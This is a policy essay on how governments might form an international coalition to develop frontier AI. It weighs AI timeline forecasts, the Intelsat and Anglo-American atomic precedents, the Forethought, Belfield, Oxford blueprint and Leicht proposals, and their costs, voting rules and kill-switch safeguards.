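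The same group's dates have also moved a great deal. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* puts Daniel Kokotajlo's approximate median for AGI at 2070 as of 2018, 2050 as of early 2020, 2030 as of November 2020 and 2027 as of the end of 2022. In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved his median for the full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August 2026 Kokotajlo, then the member with the shortest timelines, gave a 50 per cent chance of a superhuman AI researcher, a harder milestone, before 2029. He was responding to evidence, but a government can't plan a ten-year institution around the latest figure when the forecasts change this much.

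OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by September the company had a "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which would still work under human supervision and would not need to be superhuman. The date is a goal rather than a forecast, but OpenAI met its previous goal on time by its own measurements.

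The longest timelines come from the expert panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If that happened, the median date was 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039, which implies roughly a 20 per cent overall chance of AGI by 2039. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, gave a median of 2047.

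The panel counted AI as AGI only if it outperformed 90 per cent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of their useful tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. AI could automate most AI research well before it met that standard in law, accounting and the other occupations. A coalition that wants to build the first automated researcher carefully therefore has less time than the panel's AGI date implies.

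The survey also closed in May 2026, before the evidence from Anthropic. The median expert expected that by the end of the year AI would complete software tasks that take people up to 3.4 hours, with 80 per cent reliability. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 3.1 hours. This suggests that the panel underestimated the pace of progress, at least in software. Automated research may still arrive later than 2027, but a coalition would take a much larger risk by planning for 2050 than by planning for 2027.

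### Two calendars from January 2027

Suppose governments begin negotiating in January 2027. They can contract existing companies to do the work with the chips those companies already have, or found a new developer with its own data centres. The calendars below give rough estimates for both options, each on a hurried schedule and at Intelsat's pace.

Intelsat's founders took about two years to get from the American law to the interim agreements. The hurried versions assume one year for this step. The hurried and unhurried versions both assume six months for contracts and staff transfers, and another six for training and testing a model. A new developer builds in the United States. This takes 18 months with on-site power in the hurried version, and the average 24 months otherwise. It then needs another year to reach full capacity.

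| Step | Existing companies, hurried | Existing companies, Intelsat's pace | New developer, hurried | New developer, Intelsat's pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interim agreement | January 2028 | January 2029 | January 2028 | January 2029 |
| First chips at work | July 2028 | July 2029 | July 2029 | January 2031 |
| Full capacity | July 2028 | July 2029 | July 2030 | January 2032 |
| First frontier model ready | January 2029 | January 2030 | January 2031 | July 2032 |

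The hurried new developer needs four years, as long as Leicht gives a project of middle powers. The slower version would finish in January 2034 in Germany, where building takes 42 months on average. If consulting every member made each step take a fifth longer, the four schedules would slip by five to thirteen months.

If a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, every version of the coalition would be too late, because none would have even an interim agreement by then. If OpenAI meets its goal in March 2028, the hurried coalitions will be two months old and will not have trained anything. A coalition that contracts companies and hurries would finish its first model just after Kokotajlo's median date, as of August, for a superhuman researcher. A new developer would be in time only if research is not automated before 2031. The expert panel's dates leave time for all four versions, and even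 the slowest would have more than six years to spare before 2039.

A coalition that hires existing companies can be useful before it has a model of its own. In the hurried version, it could decide from July 2028 how fast those companies work and how long they test. If AI had already automated their research by then, the coalition could still slow the progress that followed. A new developer would have no such influence unless governments also ordered the companies to stop. Until its data centres opened, it would also have little to offer researchers who already had access to better models.

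The new developer could start training models sooner, from 2028, if it rented chips while it builds. It would still have to assemble a team and learn methods that the leading companies keep secret. The new European laboratory plans to start in the second quarter of 2027, which suggests that a small group can launch an organisation quickly if it doesn't try to match the leading companies' spending from the start.

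Governments could also gain time by delaying automated research. The pause Lifland recommends would do this and also show China that the United States is serious about a deal. But a negotiation at Intelsat's pace would take two years, which is three to six times the American lead of four to eight months. An American pause could cover that negotiation only if China paused too or progressed much more slowly without new American models to learn from. Even a one-year negotiation would be longer than the lead.

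### More reason to cooperate, less time to do it

Faster AI progress makes people more willing to cooperate but leaves them less time to set up a coalition. Amodei, for example, publicly supported slowing AI only after it had begun to speed up its own development. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) to ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing automated AI research. If AGI were due in 2050, governments would have time for a project as slow as ITER but much less reason to give up national programmes for it.

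An obvious response is to draft plans before the political will exists, and Intelsat's history partly supports this. In autumn 1960, a staff report for Lyndon Johnson called for a global satellite system. Two days after the Soviet Union put Yuri Gagarin into space in April 1961, John F. Kennedy asked how the United States could win the space race. Johnson recommended a moon landing and a global satellite system, and Kennedy announced both in May.

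Having an idea ready helped Kennedy decide within weeks, but another fifteen months of argument and legislation over who should own the American part followed, and then two years of negotiation. An AI plan would save more time if officials also prepared the slow parts, for instance by drafting an interim agreement, testing ways to verify it, and getting permits and grid connections for sites. They could hardly settle in advance how members would divide costs and votes, because few governments make concessions on such things before they have to.

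Some useful steps don't require a treaty. Amodei's plan begins with companies giving outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, and Anthropic has already committed to this. These evaluators could later check compliance for a coalition, so it would not have to build an inspectorate from scratch.

The most detailed plan is *AI 2040*, which the AI Futures Project spent most of a year working on. One commenter on its announcement agrees that political will could appear suddenly and that a plan must be ready, but doubts that this one would work because it would leave researchers free to share new ideas, one of which might make powerful AI possible on modest hardware. Another replied that the plan includes significant measures to slow progress in algorithms. A plan that is ready can attract support because there is no time to write a better one, so flaws in it matter more than in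 an ordinary proposal. One signatory of *Pacing the Frontier* warns that "a bad implementation can make things worse".

Plans also go out of date. *AI 2040* appeared in July and assumed that, without intervention, superintelligence would arrive in 2030. Four months later, forecasters from the same organisation estimated a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to outperform top experts at virtually everything would arrive before 2028. The two milestones differ, but a plan with fixed years would already need rewriting. A plan that tied each step to what AI can do would last longer. Phillips-Robins and colleagues, who favour a coalition of democracies, advise countries to be wary of locking themselves into particular rules for AI while the best policy is unclear.

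Interim agreements can let members start quickly and correct the terms later. Intelsat's 1964 interim terms, which gave the United States control, lasted nine years before the permanent treaty replaced them. If AI automated research within the first two or three years of a coalition, its interim terms would govern the whole period that mattered most. Allies that foresaw this would be less willing than they were in 1964 to accept a promise of later renegotiation. They would insist on their most important guarantees before signing, so the interim agreement would take longer to negotiate too.

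## A coalition led by the United States: why members would join and stay

A coalition led by the United States would start with most of the world's AI compute and the best models. The United States would have to share control of them even though it could build frontier AI alone. Its allies would have to close their own programmes in return for a small share in one that the United States mostly runs. Both sides would have to accept these terms when they sign and still accept them once the technology works.

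### Forethought's design

The most detailed proposal is the "Intelsat for AGI", which the philosopher William MacAskill published at Forethought in January 2026. The coalition would have nine founding members. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share intelligence in the Five Eyes alliance, while the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany are essential to the chip supply chain. The proposal leaves Taiwan out of the founding group, despite its chip factories, to improve the chance that China will join. Taiwan could invest later, as could other governments and very large companies.

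The United States would hold 52 per cent of the shares and the other eight founders 15 per cent between them. Later investors could buy 23 per cent. The last 10 per cent would go to all countries that refrain from training frontier models without permission. Votes would be proportional to shares, except that companies would have no votes.

Most questions need only a simple majority of the votes, which the United States holds by itself. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine). These decisions include which company builds the AI, what principles it must follow, when to deploy a model and whether to release its weights. Any four founding allies could therefore block a major decision.

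The two-thirds vote alone would protect the allies much less. If companies bought all 23 per cent of the shares on offer, and only the shares held by governments counted, the United States would have 52 votes out of 77, or 67.5 per cent, enough to pass a major decision without any ally. The rule about founders' consent would still prevent this, but the draft treaty attached to the plan leaves that rule out. Allies would gain more by putting it back than by bargaining for another percentage point or two of the votes.

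The members' ban on training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP outside the project has one exception. The project could approve a run if it verified that the resulting model could not automate much AI research. The exception makes the ban easier for companies to accept than a flat ceiling but harder to enforce, because the programming skills that customers pay for are also useful for AI research.

Nearly all the frontier training that members would have to give up takes place in the United States. The project would hire one or more existing companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and any company without a contract would have to stop frontier training. Whether the coalition passes the inside test therefore depends mainly on the US government's power over American companies.

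Half the project's data centres would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. The leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches for the data centres. Each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model weights.

### What Intelsat's members got

Forethought chose Intelsat as its model because the United States shared control of that project without much pressure to do so. Members contributed capital and paid to use the satellites. In return, they received communications services, a share of the profits, and free access to the project's inventions and technical data. They could also own and run ground stations. European governments mainly wanted the technology and a say in how the system was run.

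The voting rules favoured the United States. Votes depended on expected telephone traffic, including domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres, such as those to Hawaii. The United States began with 60.1 per cent of the votes, and a limit on newcomers' votes guaranteed it at least 50.5 per cent.

For fourteen kinds of important decision, the United States needed the support of members with another 12.5 per cent of the vote. Canada, Japan and Australia together had only 8.5 per cent, so it also needed some European support. But if members could not agree on a budget, contract or launch within 60 days, the requirement fell to 8.5 per cent, and the United States could go ahead with those three countries alone. In practice, most decisions were unanimous.

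The United States later gave up much of this power, as it had expected to. The permanent agreements of 1973 capped its votes at 40 per cent, no matter how much it used the system. Intelsat took over its own management from the American company COMSAT by 1979, and members gained a procedure for setting up separate satellite systems.

This precedent is encouraging, but the promise was fairly easy for the United States to keep because everyone expected its lead in satellites to shrink, and it wanted control mostly over early decisions, such as what type of satellite to use. Forethought acknowledges that the United States might be less willing to trade away later influence over AI if its dominance were growing.

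Satellites were also easier to share, because armed forces built their own systems and the United States could share a commercial network while keeping its military one. A general-purpose AI system could do both commercial and military work, so Forethought proposes limiting full technical access to a few close allies. The stakes were also lower for Intelsat members, who risked lower profits or worse telephone service if they lost an argument, whereas a country that lost all influence over an AGI project might lose its independence.

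### Two looser arrangements

Belfield takes the F-35 fighter programme as the closest model. The United States leads it, and allies are divided into three tiers, which reflect how much they pay, what technology they receive and how soon they get the aircraft. In Belfield's AI partnership, the United States would probably consult its allies without giving them votes. The computing clusters would be on American soil, and American security agencies would protect them. Allies could still negotiate terms before joining, object to decisions and withdraw.

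Members would use the finished model through a central service, or licensed organisations in each country would receive the weights under supervision, much as nuclear power stations receive enriched uranium. Belfield would still allow private training, but chipmakers would sell their newest chips to the project first, and perhaps eventually only to it.

After the pilot, members would decide every year or two whether to pay for the next, larger cluster. This limits how much each government risks at first, but it also gives members a chance to leave at every renewal. Belfield ranks such a partnership as safer and more legitimate than either private or purely national projects, but less feasible than both.

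Under open global investment, which needs no treaty, people, funds and governments around the world, including China's, would buy shares in one or more AI companies, probably American ones. Existing property and company law would protect these investors. This could begin immediately and would need little public money, and foreign shareholders would lose money if the company failed. But buying shares in one company doesn't shut down its rivals. If there were several companies, they would keep competing, and to leave only one, a government would have to merge or suppress the others.

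| | Forethought | Belfield | Open global investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | United States, with allied consent on major questions | United States, after consulting allies | Company boards and shareholders, under American law |
| What allies receive | Votes, profits, chips and use of the models | Use of the models, contracts | Profits and shareholder votes |
| How other frontier programmes close | Ban on large runs without approval | The project gets the newest chips | They don't, unless a government steps in |
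| Protection against an American takeover | Kill switches, data centres abroad, split weights | Threat of withdrawal | Property law, assets abroad, perhaps kill switches |

### Why the leading country would share control

What allies can offer or threaten depends on how fast American and allied leaders expect AI to change the world. In Forethought's account, American leaders might expect AI to matter about as much as electricity or the internet, or they might take seriously the chance of an intelligence explosion, in which algorithms become 100,000 times as efficient within a year and the economy doubles every year. Forethought considers the first outlook more likely, but thinks the second would be more likely to produce a joint project.

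| Reason for the United States to share control | What must be true | When the reason is strongest |
|---|---|---|
| Allies pay part of the cost | Washington is reluctant to pay alone | Leaders expect gradual change |
| Allies guarantee the supply of chips | The United States cannot soon replace their suppliers | Either, until the United States has enough chips |
| More researchers are willing to join | The project needs people who distrust a purely American one | Leaders expect gradual change |
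| Allies act as a check on power | American politicians or voters want a check | Leaders expect rapid change |
| Allies threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment or sell it to China | They would accept severe American retaliation | Leaders expect rapid change |
| Allies threaten to build a rival project | They have several years to build it | Leaders expect gradual change |
| Allies threaten cyberattacks or war | They fear losing their independence | Leaders expect rapid change |

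Sharing costs is by itself a weak reason for the United States to bring in allies. If a training run cost $1 trillion, the eight allies' 15 per cent share would come to $150 billion. That is about a fifth of what Brookings expects five American companies to invest in 2026 alone, and private investors would not ask for a veto over the AI's principles. However, Belfield says that spreading the debt over several governments might make borrowing cheaper.

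Researchers matter more if they can refuse to take part. Forethought suggests that foreign experts might not want to help one country become dominant, and that the best American researchers might accept strict security more readily in an international project. An international project's appeal to researchers would be particularly useful under a president they disliked. But if AI soon did most of the research, the project would need fewer researchers.

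The supply of chips gives allies their best bargaining position. Advanced chip factories currently need machines made by the Dutch company ASML. But an embargo stops only future chips, and those already installed keep working. Allies would be most willing to impose one when they believed AGI was close, and by then the United States might have all the chips it needed. Japan and South Korea also depend on American military protection, as Belfield points out, so they could hardly risk a long confrontation.

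The allies' threat to build a rival project is believable only if they have years to build it, and they would not have that long if AI were about to automate research. The two most plausible threats therefore work best well before AGI, when leaders are less likely to see a reason to make them.

Forethought replies that the threats hardly need to be credible, because the plan asks so little of the United States, which would keep a majority of the votes and run the project day to day. Intelsat supports this, since Washington chose to share that system without consulting its partners first. But because the United States would keep so much, the plan gives each ally little. The eight would have, on average, less than 2 per cent of the votes each.

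They might still accept, because otherwise they might have no say in AGI at all. Forethought advises a small group of democracies to form a bloc before they approach Washington, as the Europeans did in the Intelsat talks. A bloc would bargain better than eight separate governments, though the United States would have a strong incentive to offer some of the bloc's members a private deal.

Belfield adds a reason that helps with the outside test. Washington could not easily plan a surprise attack in secret if it had to persuade several allies to take part, so China might fear a joint project less than an American one. In the race model, if enmity fell from 1 to 0.6, a six-month lead would be enough for ten months of precautions. Nobody knows whether allied membership would reassure China that much, and an alliance of all its main rivals could even look more threatening.

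MacAskill has become less sure that an international project is desirable. In a note to Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, he gives two reasons. He now thinks a relatively muted intelligence explosion is more likely, and that ordinary commercial incentives are more likely to be enough to make AI do what its developers intend. METR later found that Anthropic's progress had doubled, which weakens the first reason but does not show that an explosion will follow.

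### Britain and the bomb

The United States has already ended one partnership of this kind. In 1941, Britain began the first research project to design an atomic bomb, and it helped persuade the Americans to start their own. In the *Quebec Agreement* (1943), Franklin D. Roosevelt and Winston Churchill pooled the two projects to speed up the work and avoid wasting wartime resources on large plants on both sides of the Atlantic. They promised to "never use this agency against each other". Each country also needed the other's consent to use the bomb against third parties or share information about it with them.

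The large plants were in the United States. Because the Americans bore most of the burden of production, Britain left the terms of any postwar industrial or commercial benefits to be settled later, as Arneson explained in *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, a State Department memorandum.

On 1 August 1946 President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, also known as the McMahon Act. It put nuclear technology under a civilian commission and cut Britain off from the work it had helped to start. The Quebec Agreement was secret and Congress had never approved it, so legislators had not themselves promised Britain anything.

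In January 1947 Britain decided to build its own bomb, and it tested one in October 1952. A month later, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb. The two countries did not agree to resume exchanging nuclear materials and technology until July 1958, eight months after Britain successfully tested a thermonuclear design. The Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957 probably helped change American minds too, but Britain was a more useful partner once it had its own weapons.

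Britain had contributed ideas and scientists early, and the United States could keep what it had learned from them. It could likewise keep what it learned from allies that gave an AI project their best researchers. Belfield's partnership would repeat the arrangement most closely, with the clusters on American soil and the United States making the decisions. Congressional approval would make a new agreement stronger than the 1943 agreement, although a later Congress could still override it by law.

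An ally cut off from an AI project would also find it harder to recover than Britain did. Britain took almost six years to test its own bomb. Even in a hurry, a new AI developer would need about four years, and AI might change enormously in that time. A working national programme would best protect a member from the effects of expulsion, but members would have closed theirs when they joined.

### Whether kill switches would help

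Suppose Britain had been able to shut down the American bomb plants in 1946. Threatening to do so would have been useful before the Act passed, because Congress would have had to weigh the loss of future production against the value of secrecy, and might have made an exception for Britain. The threat would have been of little use afterwards. The United States already had bombs and knew how to rebuild the plants, and by shutting them down Britain would have weakened the ally that protected it from the Soviet Union without regaining any of the information it had lost.

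A switch could do more against a takeover of an AI project than of a bomb project, because an AI system needs working chips for as long as it runs, while a finished bomb no longer needs the plant that made it. Belfield describes chips that would slow down or stop unless they regularly received a certificate signed by another party, and the allies could hold the signing keys. But the United States would have the hardware and might find a way to remove the mechanism, so engineers would have to build it deep into the chips, which would take time. The mechanism would also have to cover any other chips to which the United States could copy the model.

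Forethought accepts that the United States would plausibly refuse to let allies disable data centres on its soil. It suggests that each founder could own a fixed fraction of the chips and be able to destroy only those. If the fractions matched the founders' shares, the eight allies could together destroy 22 per cent of the chips. With effective compute growing 12-fold a year, that would set an American training programme back by about five weeks. Even destroying half the chips would delay it by only about three and a half months. If AGI already existed, the United States would still have enough chips to run a great many copies of it.

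The number of countries needed to use the switch also matters. If any one of eight allies could shut the project down, and each had a 2 per cent chance a year of doing so by mistake or in an unrelated quarrel, the chance of a needless shutdown would be about 15 per cent a year. Requiring six of the eight to agree would make needless shutdowns much rarer, but the United States could then block a justified one by winning over only three allies.

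Kill switches would therefore be most useful for making a takeover slower and more expensive while the allies still had something else the United States needed. To prevent a takeover on their own, the switches would have to cover every important American data centre. An American government willing to accept this would probably be one of the least likely to attempt a takeover.

### Slow decisions and concentrated power

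Critics fear that involving so many governments would slow the project, and Forethought answers that allies would influence only a few decisions. Intelsat's record is reassuring, since its members usually agreed. But it allowed 60 days for some disputes, and if AI development stopped during a dispute, a pause that long would use up a quarter to half of a four-to-eight-month lead. An AI project would need a deadline of days, or a rule that work continues during a dispute. American control doesn't guarantee speed either, since the US-led F-35 programme is, according to Belfield, notorious for delays and overspending.

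The other objection is that a joint project would concentrate too much power. Belfield estimates that it might reduce the number of frontier projects from about four to one. Forethought thinks the project could become a de facto world government. The danger would be greatest in that case, because the project's board would decide which principles the AI follows.

Forethought replies that this is why several democracies should share control. If one government became authoritarian, the others could oppose it. Leaders of democracies who want to rule as dictators are fairly unusual, so the typical coalition member is safer to trust with control than whichever single leader is in power. Forethought would also fix the number of votes each country has, because a country might otherwise gain control by using AGI to create huge numbers of digital citizens.

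This reply is weaker if one government settles all routine questions. An American president who wanted to misuse the project could start by choosing the managers or the data centre guards, long before any major decision came to a vote. Some of the protection therefore has to come from inside the project. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes such protections for a purely American project, including a board of technical experts with legal authority to stop the training of new models, protected ways for staff to dissent, and plans for responding to an attempt to seize power from within. A joint project could adopt all of these, and allied governments would add a check that a president could not simply dismiss.

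Whether a coalition would concentrate power depends on what would happen without it. If the United States were about to take over its AI companies anyway, adding eight governments would spread the power more widely. If the United States would otherwise leave several regulated companies in business, merging them into one project would concentrate power, and avoiding that would mean accepting competition among them.

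## A coalition without the United States and China: catching up from behind

A project without the United States and China would free its members from American control, but it would not satisfy the second premise. Its members trail in both models and chips, so they would have no lead to use for precautions. Its supporters mostly want independence rather than an end to the race. In June 2026, the US government gave them a new reason to seek independence.

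### The June cut-off

On 12 June 2026, three days after Claude Fable 5 went on sale, Anthropic received an export control directive. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to suspend access to Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent the directive. Brookings explains that Anthropic could not check its customers' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

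The letter gave no details, but Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The company replied that the technique had exposed only a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

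Leicht, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, thinks the government was worried about cyber security at home and chose export controls because they were the strongest tool available at short notice. In his view, allies lost access as "mere collateral damage". If he is right, allies have little reason to feel reassured, because the decision wasn't about them and no concession could have prevented it.

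### The Oxford blueprint

Seven months earlier, Abecassis and colleagues had warned of such a cut-off in a blueprint drafted by a researcher at Oxford and signed by 29 authors. They argue that countries without frontier AI will fall behind economically and militarily if they avoid foreign systems, but that if they rely on them, the owners can copy sensitive data, worsen the terms or stop the service. They conclude that only a joint project could be competitive, independent and affordable at the same time.

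Members would pool compute, talent and data. Germany's Jupiter supercomputer already has 24,000 AI chips, and the blueprint projected that five European "gigafactories" would have more than 100,000 each by 2027. The gigafactories matter most, but they are late. The European Commission didn't open the tender for them until 30 July 2026, according to Brookings, and it offered at most €10 billion of public money for up to seven sites.

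The blueprint's case on talent rests on its count of 87 leading researchers with ties to countries other than the United States and China. The count includes researchers who come from these countries even if they now work for an American company, so the project would have to lure many of the 87 home with high salaries and a mission they believed in. It also ranks people by citations, which are a poor guide to who can manage a frontier training run.

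Most training data is already public, so pooling data would mainly mean sharing the cost of cleaning it and having experts label it. Some companies might also contribute private data in return for preferential access to the models.

Abecassis and colleagues don't expect these resources to match American spending, so they would favor methods that need less scale, with many small exploratory projects and a few large training runs. They point to DeepSeek and Mistral, which came fairly close to the frontier for less money. They also see an unmet demand for reliable AI in industries that won't use a system they can't trust or control.

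The blueprint projects these costs for the largest training run and the largest computing cluster of each year:

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading training run | $0.5 billion | $1.1 billion | $2.8 billion | $6.6 billion |
| Leading cluster | $3 billion | $5.7 billion | $10.8 billion | $20.6 billion |

Abecassis and colleagues started from the cost of the training run for xAI's Grok 4 and the cost of the cluster for its Grok 3. They assumed that these costs would keep growing at past rates, 2.4-fold a year for runs and 1.9-fold for clusters. The cost of a run includes a share of the cost of its chips, so adding the two rows together would count some of the chip costs twice.

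### Leicht's $500 billion

Leicht's plan of June 2026 uses only methods that have already produced frontier models. A new organisation, run like a private AI company, would hire experienced staff from the American laboratories and give them an enormous amount of compute. Each government would appoint a senior official to deal with the project, and nobody else in government would give it instructions. Members would pay most of their share at the start and could not withdraw it.

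Leicht would like to include Britain, Japan and South Korea, but he doubts that they would risk their relations with Washington. The likely founders are therefore the European Union, Canada and Australia. His rough budget for four years is:

| Item | Cost | What it buys |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | $275–300 billion | 3 million chips of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, using 5 to 6 gigawatts |
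| Political support | $80 billion | Cheaper electricity for households and industry, payments to regions with data centres and to people whom the project harms |
| Staff | $65 billion | About 3,150 people |
| Acquisitions | $25 billion | About half of the coalition's existing AI industry |
| Interim computing | $25 billion | Rented chips and repurposed public supercomputers |
| Energy | $13 billion | $10 billion for grids and power plants, $3 billion for running costs |
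| AI coding agents | $3 billion | Access to foreign systems for the first 18 months |

These items add up to between $486 billion and $511 billion. The staff budget is so large because the project would have to pay cash instead of offering shares that might soar in value. Leicht sets aside $2.5 billion for about seven founders, $10 billion for 150 senior researchers and $40 billion for 3,000 other staff. At least another $10 billion would compensate recruits for shares they gave up by leaving their old employers.

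Leicht would buy companies such as Mistral and Cohere for their teams and data, but would not build the project around them, because he thinks top researchers see them as failed competitors. He calls the money for political support "a package of bribes" and says it is needed because voters may come to dislike AI before the project achieves anything.

Leicht admits that his numbers could be off by a lot, and some look wrong. Salaries of $5–8 million a year for 150 senior researchers come to less than $5 billion over four years, half of what he budgets. But electricity for 5 to 6 gigawatts, at $70 per megawatt-hour, would use up his $3 billion for running costs in about a year. Neither correction would change the total by more than a few per cent. The total depends far more on whether the project needs 3 million chips.

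That estimate is based on the expansion one major American laboratory had already planned. The project would serve fewer customers but need more chips for research, and Leicht expects the Americans to keep adding to their plans. His price works out to nearly $100,000 per chip, including the building. He assumes an inexperienced buyer in a crowded market would pay more than the large American companies do.

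### Why the two estimates differ so much

Leicht's figure for chips and data centres is about fourteen times the blueprint's figure for the leading cluster of 2028. Much of the difference arises because the blueprint gives the price of one cluster in one year, which Abecassis and colleagues say is not an annual budget. If the same trend continued and a project bought a leading cluster every year from 2027 to 2030, it would pay about $145 billion, or half of Leicht's figure.

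The trend also seems to have been too slow. The blueprint projected that the leading cluster of 2026 would cost $5.7 billion. According to Leicht, Anthropic was paying $1.25 billion a month that year to rent xAI's Colossus cluster, so five months' rent exceeded that projection. Rent includes electricity and the owner's profit, but the gap is still large. The blueprint notes that Amodei had expected training runs of $5–10 billion by 2026, several times its own projection.

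About $210 billion of Leicht's budget pays for things other than the project's own chips and data centres. The blueprint's projections leave out salaries, acquisitions and political support. Its text does say that infrastructure would cost tens of billions and that staying at the frontier requires constant research, including failed attempts, but it gives no total for this.

The remaining disagreement is over whether better methods can replace some of the chips. Abecassis and colleagues hope so, but Leicht considers it a long shot because a company with more chips and researchers would probably find such methods first. Gundlach and colleagues found that the largest gains from better methods need scale, which favours Leicht. Barnett's catalogue of innovations that took little compute to develop gives some support to Abecassis and colleagues.

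Even the lower figures far exceed what governments have committed. The new European laboratory's initial funding would buy about 12,000 chips at Leicht's price. Brookings estimates that even a narrower effort in industrial AI would need several hundred billion dollars, whereas existing European and national programmes could plausibly supply tens of billions. The European Union could borrow more, but its members would have to agree unanimously on the budget, and repayments on its pandemic borrowing begin in 2028.

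### Two years to a frontier model

Leicht expects the project to have a rudimentary model, a few months behind the frontier, within months of opening its first data centres. If things went well, the project might deploy a frontier model about two years after its launch. This estimate excludes the negotiations and assumes the project rents chips, since a new data centre can take more than two years to build. As evidence that governments can move quickly, Leicht cites Germany, which built liquefied gas terminals within ten months during the 2022 energy crisis.

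A project that began nine months behind, roughly the French lag in 2025, would have to move almost 1.4 times as fast as the leader to catch up in two years. If it also stopped for six months of safety tests, it would have to move more than 1.8 times as fast for the remaining 18 months. The board would therefore face strong pressure to shorten the tests, even if its members were not racing each other.

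The project would also have to keep up after reaching the frontier. Leicht thinks a frontier model would be useful for about three months before newer ones overtook it. American companies pay for the next model with revenue from the last, but the project would start with few customers. He expects governments to buy its models first and perhaps to push private companies to use them.

Abecassis and colleagues reply that a joint project wouldn't have to chase profits or market share, and that competition for researchers who care about responsible development could encourage other developers to behave better. This could reduce commercial pressure, but a coalition that wants a frontier model for its own security still has a reason to hurry, and it would add another competitor to the race.

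### Dependence on American chips and AI agents

A project meant to escape American control would need American chips from the start, as the blueprint acknowledges in its notes. Japan has the same problem. Noetra, a Japanese industrial AI project, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, and Brookings points out that this leaves it exposed to American law.

The US government has sometimes let Nvidia sell chips to China, partly because a ban gives China more reason to develop its own. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation, Leicht argued that this concern would not protect Europe from a ban, because Europe could not produce competitive chips within five years even if Washington stopped the sales. Nvidia would be the project's best ally, because it wants more customers and has influence in Washington.

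AI agents are the other weak point. Leicht expects them to make up most of the workforce at a frontier developer by 2027. The project would have none of its own at first, and Anthropic already restricts the use of its best models for frontier AI development. He hopes that a competitor such as OpenAI would sell the project access to its models, perhaps because it did not take the project seriously. Otherwise, the project would have to start with Chinese open models.

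Weaker agents alone could make it impossible for the project to catch up. If its agents were as far behind as the outsider's in the earlier example, the project would move at about three-quarters of the leader's pace even with equal chips, and would fall another three months behind every year. Until it had good agents of its own, it would need many more chips or much better ideas just to keep up.

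### Chipmaking equipment as a shield

Leicht proposes a "coercion shield" against an American chip ban. If Washington blocked chip sales to the project, the coalition would stop supplying things that American companies need to make more chips. These include raw materials, ASML's machines for printing the finest circuits and, if South Korea joined, memory chips. The threat would also be aimed at Nvidia, giving it a strong reason to lobby for the project.

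In return, the coalition would ask only for permission to keep buying chips. Leicht thinks the Americans would probably dismiss a European project as hopeless and would rather tolerate it than risk their own supply. He still calls the shield "a highly risky bet", because the coalition would use up most of its bargaining power protecting a single project.

*The Future's Not Set*, guywj's reply to Leicht, argues that ASML gave Europe almost no influence in past negotiations over export controls, because the United States could always escalate in trade, finance or security. Leicht accepts this danger. He told 80,000 Hours that Washington could reduce intelligence sharing or its help for Ukraine, and that no clever AI policy would solve that.

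The shield would also be weakest for the coalition Leicht considers most likely. Without Japan and South Korea, that coalition would lose most of its control over memory chips and much of its control over equipment. A new project would have almost no chips in stock, so the coalition would probably suffer first in a long standoff.

Leicht suggests that the shield would need to last only until the project's chips were running. But the project would have to keep buying chips to hold its share of world compute, so the coalition would need to maintain the threat for as long as it wanted to compete.

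Brookings would make the mutual dependence more visible, so that both sides see a reason for restraint. It would not use these supplies as a threat, because threats would invite the confrontation that middle powers want to avoid. This approach is safer if Washington is willing to show restraint, but it offers little protection if Washington has already decided to stop the project.

### Staying a few months behind

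A cheaper plan would be to stay a little behind the frontier. Leicht distinguishes two kinds of "fast follower". The first does all its own research but is a few months slower than the leaders, so it costs almost as much as a frontier project and never has the best product to sell. The second copies the leaders, for instance by distillation, and works only as long as it can see and use their models.

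Leicht argues that neither is worth a great joint effort. If the United States keeps its best models secret, others cannot copy them, and a model several months old will not protect a country from rivals with better ones. If the best models remain on sale, buying them is cheaper. He fears that governments would agree to spend only a fraction of the $500 billion and end up with a company that depends on subsidies. He thinks they should either fund a project that could realistically reach the frontier or not start one.

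The blueprint also gives reasons to doubt a strategy of following the leaders. Security agencies might prevent the release of powerful open models, and some licences already forbid military use. A follower would need continuous subsidies, while the leaders could pay for new research out of their revenue. Once AI could do most AI research, the gap might grow quickly.

But a government doesn't know whether access will stay open. A follower could be insurance against losing it suddenly, because the country would already have staff and data centres. Abecassis and colleagues argue similarly that even if their project never reached the frontier, it would bring researchers home, produce useful data and build infrastructure. If AI progress levelled off, members would have lost little.

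This insurance would have added little during the June cut-off. Anthropic's other models stayed available, so foreign customers could go back to a slightly older one, and a European model a few months behind would have been little better. It would have mattered much more if Washington had cut off every American model. Brookings suggests keeping open models as a fallback for that case, which would cost far less than training new ones. But many of the best open models are Chinese, and some governments would not want to use them in hospitals or power grids.

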